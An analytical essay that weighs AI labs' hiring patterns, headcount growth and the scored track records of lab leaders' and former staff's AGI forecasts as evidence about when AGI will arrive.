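| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
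| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of go-to-market), a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI also had 21 openings for work on its own chips, 15 for the consumer device and seven for robotics. The chip jobs made up 3% of its listings, so it had about 700 openings, including roughly 200 in go-to-market and 50 in research. From the job descriptions, Denain and Hutcheson inferred that the device was portable, had a camera and would run AI models on its own chip.

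These figures don't show a retreat from research. The study gives no earlier figure for research, so it can't show whether research's share of openings fell. Jobs outside go-to-market fell from 83% of Anthropic's openings to 69%, but their number still rose if total openings grew by more than about 20%. Anthropic's workforce was growing much faster than that.

Denain and Hutcheson warn that job postings don't measure headcount. A team with 20 openings may be large and growing, or may not exist yet, and one advertisement for a research engineer may lead to ten hires, one or none. *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), from the job-board archive FirstIn, listed 749 open roles at OpenAI in August. The oldest, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been up for 3.2 years. FirstIn suggests that such jobs are hard to fill, but OpenAI may instead keep hiring through one general advertisement,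 in which case a count of postings understates research hiring.

An anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), found a similar go-to-market share, 29%, at OpenAI in May. It also asserts that OpenAI's trust and safety jobs exist to satisfy government contracts rather than to serve the company's mission, but a job advertisement can't show that sort of motive.

Job postings are better at showing what a company needs now. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, covers six Chinese companies. ByteDance wanted an engineer to make its models run faster using Nvidia's software, so it evidently still relied on Nvidia chips. Another ByteDance posting favoured applicants who knew Chinese chips. Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek, all much smaller companies, were recruiting for their own data centres.

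The advertisements could not show how many chips of each kind a company had, so Wu and colleagues could only guess that Chinese labs often run models on domestic chips but rarely pretrain large ones on them. The postings matched company accounts where the researchers could compare the two. Z.ai mostly advertised jobs selling to businesses, and it earned 74% of its 2025 revenue by running models on customers' own infrastructure. MiniMax mostly advertised marketing jobs, and about 70% of its revenue came from consumers. So postings can describe a company's current business quite well, but they don't necessarily show what its leaders expect in 2029.

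### Headcount plans

In March 2026 OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report that Tetley (2026) summarises. The new staff would work in product development, engineering, research and sales, and some would help businesses use OpenAI's tools, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). In July the company said it would more than triple its Dublin office to 350 people, as The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026) reports.

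OpenAI's workforce has roughly doubled every year since late 2023, and its 2026 plan to hire 3,500 people in nine months continues that trend. The plan is therefore weaker evidence that the company expects to need people for years than it first appears.

Anthropic has grown faster. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported that it went from 85 people to 300 in 2023. It had about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its workforce multiplied by about 3.5 in 2023, by 3.1 in 2024 and by 2.7 a year since then. This slight slowdown is normal as companies get bigger. A forecaster who knew these growth rates would have learned almost nothing from either company's hiring in 2026.

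### The sceptic's case

Sceptics of short timelines still have a serious argument based on ordinary business activity. A new salesperson needs months to learn the product and win customers, and a consumer device usually takes years to design, manufacture and sell. If AI could soon do all this work better and more cheaply, a lab would do better to put its money, computing power and managers' attention into building that AI first. Lab leaders have the best view of the technology, and they spend far more on salaries and product launches than on making statements about AGI. Sceptics therefore argue that when the statements and the spending conflict, outsiders should give more weight to the spending.

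Anthropic's hiring of engineers seems to conflict especially clearly with its leaders' statements about automation. Mike Krieger, who heads the company's experimental products group, said in early 2026 that Claude was writing effectively all the code for most of the company's products, ITPro reports. Chief executive Dario Amodei still expected AI to automate software engineering completely. Yet the company was hiring more technical staff than before, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's study of its own workforce.

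In early 2026, matheus-popst, a user of the forum LessWrong, collected fourteen arguments of this type in an essay titled *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy*. People argue, for example, that if superintelligence were near, OpenAI wouldn't be selling ads or taking a cut of online shopping, its staff wouldn't be selling their shares, and Anthropic wouldn't be advertising for software developers. The author thinks all of this is compatible with the labs expecting superintelligence soon, but admits that many of the essay's claims lack sources.

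### Would a believer behave differently?

One reply is that hedging is cheap. A lab can employ a couple of hundred engineers to build health features and advertising in case progress stalls. If it didn't and progress did stall, it could lose to Google. Suppose a product will be worthless if AGI arrives before it pays off. It is still worth launching if

chance that AGI comes first < 1 − (cost ÷ return if AGI doesn't come first)

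A product that would return three times its cost is worth launching unless the company thinks AGI is more than 67% likely to come first. Leaders would go ahead whether they put that chance at 5% or 50%. Launching a product expected to return only 1.2 times its cost would be more revealing, because it makes sense only if the company puts the chance below 17%. Outsiders seldom know what return a company expects.

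Many ordinary investments also pay off quickly. Suppose a salesperson costs $500,000 a year, sells nothing for six months and then brings in profit at a rate of $2 million a year. They would cover their cost within eight months, so even a lab that expected AGI in two years should hire them.

Device and robotics jobs together made up about 3% of OpenAI's openings in Epoch AI's counts, which suggests that the company's hedges were small in staff terms. But staff are not a lab's largest expense. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on personnel and $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, EconoTimes reports. The sceptic therefore has a stronger case when pointing to products that use a lot of computing power, such as OpenAI's video app Sora, than when pointing to sales teams, because computing power used to make videos can't train the next model at the same time.

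Another reply is that revenue pays for training. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in those six months, far more than it spent on computing. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) puts its computing commitments at about $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion. Anthropic needs much more revenue to meet those commitments, however soon it expects AGI.

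Only one of DeepSeek's 47 openings was in sales, and a hedge fund, High-Flyer, backs the company. Google DeepMind also advertises few sales jobs, because Google's existing sales staff sell its models. These arrangements explain the small number of sales openings more simply than the sceptic's reasoning, which would imply that both companies expect AGI sooner than OpenAI does.

The LessWrong essay also argues that investors look at revenue rather than at what models can do, so a lab that wants to raise money has to promise things like advertising income and then deliver them. OpenAI's recent behaviour fits this. On 3 December 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's main goal would be "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that arrives sooner. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reports that Brockman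 gave the coming stock market listing as a reason, since investors would examine the company's business figures more closely.

Brockman also told staff to plan six months ahead rather than two years, because "two years is an eternity in AI". This could mean that he expects enormous changes by 2028, but it could also reflect the company's need for money. On the day he sent the memo, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled nearly 20% below target. The company also expected to burn $45 billion in cash during 2026, so its executives would want money quickly however far away AGI was.

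However, the essay goes too far in claiming that a lab can't tell investors it is trying to build superintelligence because they wouldn't believe it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks Anthropic tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible in the filing. So a lab can tell investors about such ambitions and still present itself as a normal company.

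Together, the replies succeed, but they also make the labs' ordinary business nearly useless as evidence in either direction. The essay criticises sceptics for treating hiring as proof that AI doesn't work when they would treat cost-cutting as proof too. But its own explanations are almost as flexible, and hiring can't support early AGI if every hiring pattern fits it. Suppose a lab would sell products and hire salespeople with 95% probability if AGI is near and 99% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.96, so seeing the lab do both lowers a 20% probability that AGI is near to about 19%.

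### Teaching models to make slides

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a more specific sceptical argument, based on how labs train their models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) observed that a supply chain of companies was building practice environments where models learn particular tasks, such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't need to practise on every piece of software they might use. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, Patel argued, this "pre-baking" is pointless, and if they won't, "AGI is not imminent".

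Patel disputed the reply that labs need this kind of training to build an AI researcher, which would then work out how to make AI learn better. He thought it implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem humans had failed to solve for decades. He also argued that a lab could automate a researcher like Ilya Sutskever without first teaching its models to make slides as a consultant does. He inferred from the labs' actions that they expect models to remain poor at generalising and at learning on the job.

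Patel's either-or argument leaves out timing. A lab might expect that models will be able to learn on the job in three years, and still train one on Excel today because banks will pay for it next quarter. Patel did answer a related point, that it may be more efficient to teach a skill once during training than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepted this for common tools like browsers, but said that most jobs depend on company-specific knowledge, which labs can't teach in advance. His answer is a good reason to doubt that this kind of training will lead to AGI by itself, but a weaker reason to think the labs doubt it, since Excel skills bring in revenue either way.

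The labs also had evidence that reinforcement learning worked. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, says OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. It says that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from training after pretraining, mainly from a large increase in reinforcement learning. A lab that saw such gains would naturally buy more training environments, even if it had no opinion about when AGI would arrive.

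Epoch AI's study suggests that the labs were also working on broader training. Anthropic was hiring for a team called Universes, which builds highly realistic settings where models practise long tasks. OpenAI was seeking researchers to develop training methods that use simulators and self-play, in which a model learns by competing against or working with copies of itself. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce or label training data. This mix of hiring doesn't seem to commit the labs to either side of Patel's argument.

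Patel expected AGI, which he defined as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, within "the next decade or two". He also expected AI models to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. By late 2026, OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year, and Anthropic's was about $67 billion, based on multiplying its third-quarter sales by four. AI therefore seems to be becoming useful faster than he expected, though strong sales don't show that models can learn on the job.

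### Why hire engineers if Claude writes the code?

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, answered this question in February 2026. He said that people still had to prompt the AI, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build, and that engineers were "more important than ever".

Demand for software engineers could keep rising until shortly before AI fully automates their work, and then collapse. If AI does 90% of the work on each piece of software and a human does the remaining 10%, one engineer can produce up to ten times as much. That makes each engineer more valuable to the company, which may want more of them if there is enough useful software to build. Once AI can do the last 10% too, the company no longer needs them.

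Anthropic's staff seem to be slowing down its AI agents. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond, according to a Korean summary of the same study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). In TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described weeks-long pushes of more than 90 hours a week, which the companies wouldn't need if AI could already do those employees' work.

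New engineers take time to become useful, so engineering vacancies are decent evidence that a lab doesn't expect to automate its engineers within a few months. They are very weak evidence about what it expects in two or three years.

### Hiring signs that would mean more

Some changes in hiring would be harder to explain away. Forecasters could write down in advance what each would mean, as in this table.

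| What to watch | Suggests AGI is nearer | Suggests AGI is further off | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research hiring | Falls while models improve at least as fast | Grows while models improve more slowly | OpenAI planned to hire more researchers in 2026 |
| Jobs helping customers adopt AI | Shrink while sales grow | Keep growing through several stronger generations of models | Growing at OpenAI and Anthropic up to March 2026 |
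| Junior technical hiring | Falls in number because AI does the work | Recovers while AI use keeps rising | Share fell at Anthropic, number unclear |
| Automated-research teams | Take over work from human researchers | Close, or move to ordinary products | Both labs working on self-improvement |

Denain and Hutcheson think the labs are hiring for adoption jobs because customers struggle to make full use of AI. Patel argues that real AGI would be easier to bring into a company than a human employee, since it could read all the firm's messages and documents in minutes. If he is right, a lab close to AGI should soon need fewer people to install its products. The rise in adoption jobs is the best evidence in Epoch AI's data for the sceptics, though it reflects the models of early 2026 rather than the ones the labs expect to build.

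Anthropic has already reported slower hiring of juniors and attributed it to AI. Token Runner quotes Anthropic's finding that juniors fell from 27% of technical hires to 9% after early 2025, and from 21% of technical staff to 14%. But the company tripled in size, so the number of juniors it hired may not have fallen. If it had made 100 technical hires in a year before the change and 300 in a year after, it would have hired 27 juniors in both years. A famous company about to go public can also attract more experienced applicants than it used to. Wu and colleagues found that American labs asked for 5.5 years of experience on average in June 2026, compared with 1.6 at Chinese labs. They attribute part of this difference to China's emphasis on recruiting graduates.

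Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the finding. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarises a Guardian story in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, weeks before the company was due to sell shares. The Korean summary says the report compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and that its authors acknowledged that the timing of adoption was not random. Keen or unusually productive engineers may have started earlier.

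*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes interviews that Anthropic's researchers held with people at 58 of its customers. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described somebody losing a job. One company had cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety rather than to represent the economy. The interviews are evidence that AI can already replace some work, but they don't show what the labs expect next.

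Revenue per employee at Anthropic rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in the year to September 2026. At the old ratio, the company would have needed about 25,000 people to earn what it did with 5,300. The increase is weak evidence of how much work AI does, because software companies can often sell to many more customers without hiring in proportion.

A lab that sets up a dedicated team for automated research thinks the idea is worth trying, but it may not expect to succeed soon. A lab that feared losing to a rival would try even if it thought success was unlikely, and Anthropic cites that fear in its filing.

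A fall in research hiring while research sped up would be much stronger evidence, because a lab that cut back on researchers too early would lose ground to its rivals. No such fall was visible by December 2026. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic's research agents were working 19 hours for every hour its research staff worked, and its engineers were each submitting 5.1 times as many code changes as in December 2025, but the company was still hiring more technical people.

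Output is also hard to measure. SmarterX reports that Anthropic said in June its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to Fortune (2026), the company cautioned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measured the number of lines of code and not their quality. To spot the change from outside, forecasters would need regular counts of research hires, which they can't get from job postings, and a measure of how fast the models were improving.

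## How reliable are forecasts and warnings made by company leaders and staff?

Dated forecasts can be proved wrong, whereas hiring is consistent with almost any timeline. Lab leaders, staff and former staff have been making dated forecasts for several years, and enough of the dates have passed to check how accurate they were.

### What speakers stand to gain or lose

An early date for AGI helps a company raise money, because investors will pay more for a share of something that may soon do most of the world's work. It helps with recruitment too, since many researchers want to be where AGI happens, and it gets the speaker into the news. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, accuses Musk, who founded the lab xAI, of forecasts that miss "invariably in the same self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction". He also complains that technology reporters usually repeat these forecasts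 without mentioning the speaker's record. If so, a leader who misses a date loses little. (Marcus gets attention for doubting them, so he has an incentive of his own.)

Forecasting early dates can also work against a company's interests, because saying that AI may soon be dangerous invites regulation. In September 2026 the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on every frontier lab to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). But the federal government showed little interest in slowing development. Axios quotes the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that month "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. A lab that expects no regulation to follow risks little by issuing grave warnings.

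When a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue it over statements that misled them. American law protects a company's forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, but this protection doesn't cover an initial public offering. A lab's lawyers will therefore want its stock market filing to contain many warnings and few dates. If the filing gives no date for AGI, that reflects the company's wariness of lawsuits and is very little evidence of what its leaders expect.

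The leaders may sincerely believe their forecasts. Executives in many industries are overconfident, and people who found an AGI company usually believed in AGI already. Since a sincere leader and a cynical one might name the same early date, a leader's track record is a better guide to reliability than guesses about motive.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

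He took many of the questions from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
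| Longest software task AI completes with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panelists) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks people do with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also misread low benchmark scores. Scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects two more points a year will guess far too low.

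Progress did not exceed every forecast. Todd's median forecast for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which looks too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Other scorers reached different conclusions. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The medians were also close on most other benchmarks, although forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, add that the same respondents overestimated the score on a coding benchmark (88% forecast, 81% actual) and underestimated the labs' revenue by about half. The claim about "almost everyone"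 is therefore too strong for 2025, at least among people interested enough in AI to fill in that survey.

The superforecasters' poor results may be specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 contest about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

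The leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that records "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true, and Musk, Amodei and Altman had each made one of the four that failed. The loudest predictions are usually the boldest, so this poor record is a selection effect. Todd's more favorable verdict has a similar weakness, because leaders choose what to predict and how to word it, while panelists answer the questions they are given.

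### Why these scores may not carry over to AGI

A forecaster can be right about a benchmark and wrong about when AI will be able to do a job, because real work is often messier and harder to check than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own work. The benchmark-based estimates of the length of task AI could handle with 80% reliability were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If task lengths double every four months, a factor of 33 is about 20 months of progress. Naam also found that the gap was widening.

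The questions in Todd's table are also closely related. Someone who expected the faster trend to continue would have done well on nearly all of them, so five good answers are only slightly stronger evidence of skill than one. Lab leaders would probably have predicted rapid progress even if it had been about to slow down. Their success over these 18 months is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it seems, and a period of slow progress would be a better test.

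Errors can also grow the further ahead a forecast looks. Under Todd's rule, a forecast may take up to three times as long to come true as the leader said. For a six-month forecast, that means a delay of at most a year. Anthropic's March 2025 forecast, which I discuss below, looked about 22 months ahead, so the same rule would give a range from January 2027 to September 2030. Nobody knows whether the rule works that far ahead.

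Experts' long-range forecasts can be just as wrong by being too late. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI's model solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Maths suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers, so other kinds of work may not follow as quickly. But the survey shows that a distant date isn't safe to rely on by default, even when it comes from many experts.

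### "90 percent of the code"

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where it wrote essentially all of it. The 90% forecast was due to come true by September 2025. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly.

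In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt concluded from these remarks and from private conversations with employees that the true share was nearer 50% of lines of merged code, meaning code that goes into a shared codebase. The share might have been close to 90% if it included scripts that people ran once and threw away, but most people wouldn't take Amodei to mean that.

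By May 2026 the share of merged code was above 80%, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). Fourteen months after the forecast, the official figure was still lower than the one Amodei had called true seven months earlier. The forecast was wrong by its own date even if it referred only to Anthropic, and much further off if it referred to all the world's programmers. *2025 in AI predictions*, a graded list, marks it "False in the relevant sense".

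Still, the share had been in single digits in February 2025, so Amodei was right that it would rise very fast. Greenblatt, who had expected the forecast to fail, reckoned he had won "a little over 1 bit" of credit from Amodei. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2, so a reader who had thought the two men's views of the pace of progress equally likely should have moved only to odds of a little over 2 to 1 in Greenblatt's favour.

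Even if the forecast had come true on time, it would have been weak evidence about AGI. AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code.

According to *The Chorus of Warnings*, Amodei made a similar forecast at Davos in January 2026, saying that AI would replace "most software engineers' work" within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest. He was roughly right about Anthropic if "work" means writing code, but not if it means the engineer's whole job, because the company was still hiring more engineers in the autumn.

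### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic's March 2025 forecast to the US government matters more because it was the company's official position. The company expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Amodei describes it more fully as a system that can work alone for weeks, do anything a person can do at a computer, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

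Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns Anthropic's forecast into a claim that outsiders can check. Greenblatt reasoned that the predicted system should be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all the remote scientific work at most companies or labs in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would consider the forecast false. In late 2025 he gave it a 6% chance of coming true, mainly because it required progress far faster than existing trends.

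Greenblatt also regretted that Anthropic had given no intermediate milestones, so he worked some out. He took the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo's group, and compressed it to reach powerful AI in March 2027. On this schedule, AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September. By December it would be able to do virtually all of their work.

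The figures for 2026 are hard to compare with this schedule. The average of 4 in Anthropic's April staff survey was well ahead of it, while Kokotajlo's August estimate of 2 was well behind. The December milestone is easier to assess. Anthropic was still recruiting engineers, and in September it had reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, which is far from virtually all of it even on a generous reading of "leads" (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

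AI has come closest to the forecast in mathematics. Todd notes that, besides the Millennium Prize problem, it had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. A human with that record would have the highest honours in the field. But the forecast also covered biology and engineering, and it was for a system that could carry out whole projects.

In December 2026 the forecast is therefore still open, and it will probably fail. That would not show that Anthropic had been unreasonable. Greenblatt assumed that "we expect" meant a probability of about 50%, and half of all such forecasts should fail. Progress seems to have been slower than Anthropic forecast but faster than Greenblatt expected. He had expected AI to make research engineers perhaps twice as fast by early 2027. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models as a whole were already improving twice as fast as before.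 Those are different quantities, but doubling the overall rate of progress would normally require engineers to become more than twice as fast.

### Musk's moving date

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", but this did not happen. He later named the end of 2026, and on 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

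Over about 29 months, Musk's predicted date for AGI moved back by 24 months. His first forecast put AGI 21 months away, and his latest put it 16 months away. Marcus says that Musk quietly pushed the date back and never replied when Marcus twice offered to bet him a million dollars.

In Musk's favor, his new forecast is more ambitious, since doing everything digital at a superhuman level is arguably harder than being smarter than one person. It also allows slightly less time and isn't due for another year. But a forecaster who had followed Musk's record could have guessed that he would name a date one or two years away, so the new forecast gave them almost no reason to change their own estimate.

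### Two former OpenAI employees

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety at OpenAI before publishing the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and by AGI he meant models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Nobody can fairly call this forecast wrong yet, because it is a claim about plausibility and still has a year to run.

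Several of his other predictions are easier to grade. He expected effective computing power to grow about tenfold a year, with more training computation and better algorithms each contributing a factor of about three, and this proved roughly right. Spending on data centres grew even faster than he expected. He sketched a scenario in which one big technology company's AI revenue reached about $100 billion a year around mid-2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic reached that figure only when combined. The US government has not started the secret AGI project that he expected by 2027 or 2028.

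His clearest mistake was to think that open models would fall behind as American labs kept their methods secret. Open models have stayed within months of the frontier, which undermines his argument that secrecy would give the United States a lasting lead.

In 2021, a year before OpenAI hired him, Kokotajlo wrote a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a somewhat garbled but "basically reasonable" history of the next four years, although Scott Alexander, who wrote that article to announce *AI 2027*, co-wrote the scenario with Kokotajlo. OpenAI limited how much Kokotajlo could speculate in public, so he couldn't publish the promised sequel until he had left.

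That sequel was *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, which describes AI reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo have been grading it themselves. In February 2026 they found that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

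The predictions varied considerably in accuracy around this average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The best score on a standard coding benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. Contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and labs were less secure than predicted. The group most misjudged how much attention the public would give AI. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo therefore both predicted the labs' own growth better than the behaviour of people outside the labs, about whom working at OpenAI had given them no special insight.

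Kokotajlo's group deserves credit for publishing checkable predictions, but its assessment of their accuracy depends on the method used. In February, it put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace when it averaged over categories of prediction, and 75% when it averaged over individual predictions. Naam compared task lengths instead and got a far worse result. The task lengths implied by *AI 2027* were 111 times those OpenAI observed in its own work and 114 times those Google observed in its own. Progress at three-quarters of the predicted pace can't by itself explain a gap of almost seven doublings, so much of the gap must come from real research tasks being harder than benchmark tasks.

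The title of the AI 2027 scenario has also misled people. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), AI Futures Project complains that newspapers treated 2027 as a confident prediction. It was the year the forecasters considered most likely, which can be earlier than the median. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Some newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median, and so overstated how much later the forecast had become.

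### Remarks, filings and petitions

Forecasters should judge a statement partly by where it was made. Greenblatt distrusts Amodei's offhand remarks when they suit the company, but he trusts precise factual claims in Anthropic's system cards (the technical reports that accompany its models) because more people check them before publication. The two figures for AI-written code support his view, since the 90% figure came from an interview and the lower, later one came from a published report.

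This advantage mostly disappears when the statement is about the future. Anthropic made its "powerful AI" forecast in a formal document, but nobody at the company could have verified it, and there is no penalty for having been too hopeful. Investors can likewise rely on the revenue figures in stock market filings far more than on any description of what AI will become. Fundraising pitches are the weakest evidence, because the speaker benefits immediately if investors believe an early date and receives the money long before that date arrives.

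Petitions depend much less on one person's judgement or motives. On 28 July 2026, lab employees published "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list from the first day has 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Willison gives a total of 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The total later passed 1,350.

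The statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* contains very little about dates. The closest it comes is a sentence noting that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Someone who thought this would take ten years could probably sign in good conscience, because the sentence describes what companies believe and includes the word "could".

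Signing wasn't very risky, either. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). About a quarter of the first day's signatories stayed anonymous, so some evidently still saw a risk. Coxon, by contrast, gave up his job and his Anthropic shares when he resigned.

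The 1,324 signatures are also less striking given how many people could have signed. Zeki Data counted 20,900 research and advanced engineering staff at ten AI companies, and 1,324 is about 6% of that. Many of the other 94% may have agreed but never got round to signing, or thought a petition would achieve nothing. The petition is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI extends well beyond a few dissidents, but weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

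A statement against interest, meaning one that would hurt the speaker if people believed it, is usually more credible. The labs' warnings that their products might kill everyone could hurt them, but the warnings also imply that the products are powerful, and the labs' sales have soared while they issued them. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called for a global pause mechanism in the same paper that gave its figures on how much code Claude writes. Anthropic's paper could both frighten regulators and impress investors.

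The petition's request isn't clearly against the labs' interests either. The signatories accept that a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind, so they want a framework that would apply to every lab. If all the labs slowed equally, the leading labs would stay ahead and might save money.

When a company's lobbying on binding rules conflicts with its public warnings, the lobbying is better evidence of its priorities, because it costs money and affects what the company is allowed to do. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require. A lab could sincerely fear its own technology and still dislike a particular bill.

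### Does a change of date tell more than the date?

Changes in a leader's forecast can be informative even when the leader is biased, as long as the bias and the definition of the forecast event stay the same. Suppose a chief executive always names a date three years earlier than the one they believe. If the stated date moves from 2032 to 2029, their real estimate has moved from 2035 to 2032.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have unusually complete forecasting records because dated posts contain most of their past medians. The medians are for the arrival of AGI, which they define as AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the older figures are rough conversions from forecasts on similar questions.

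| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
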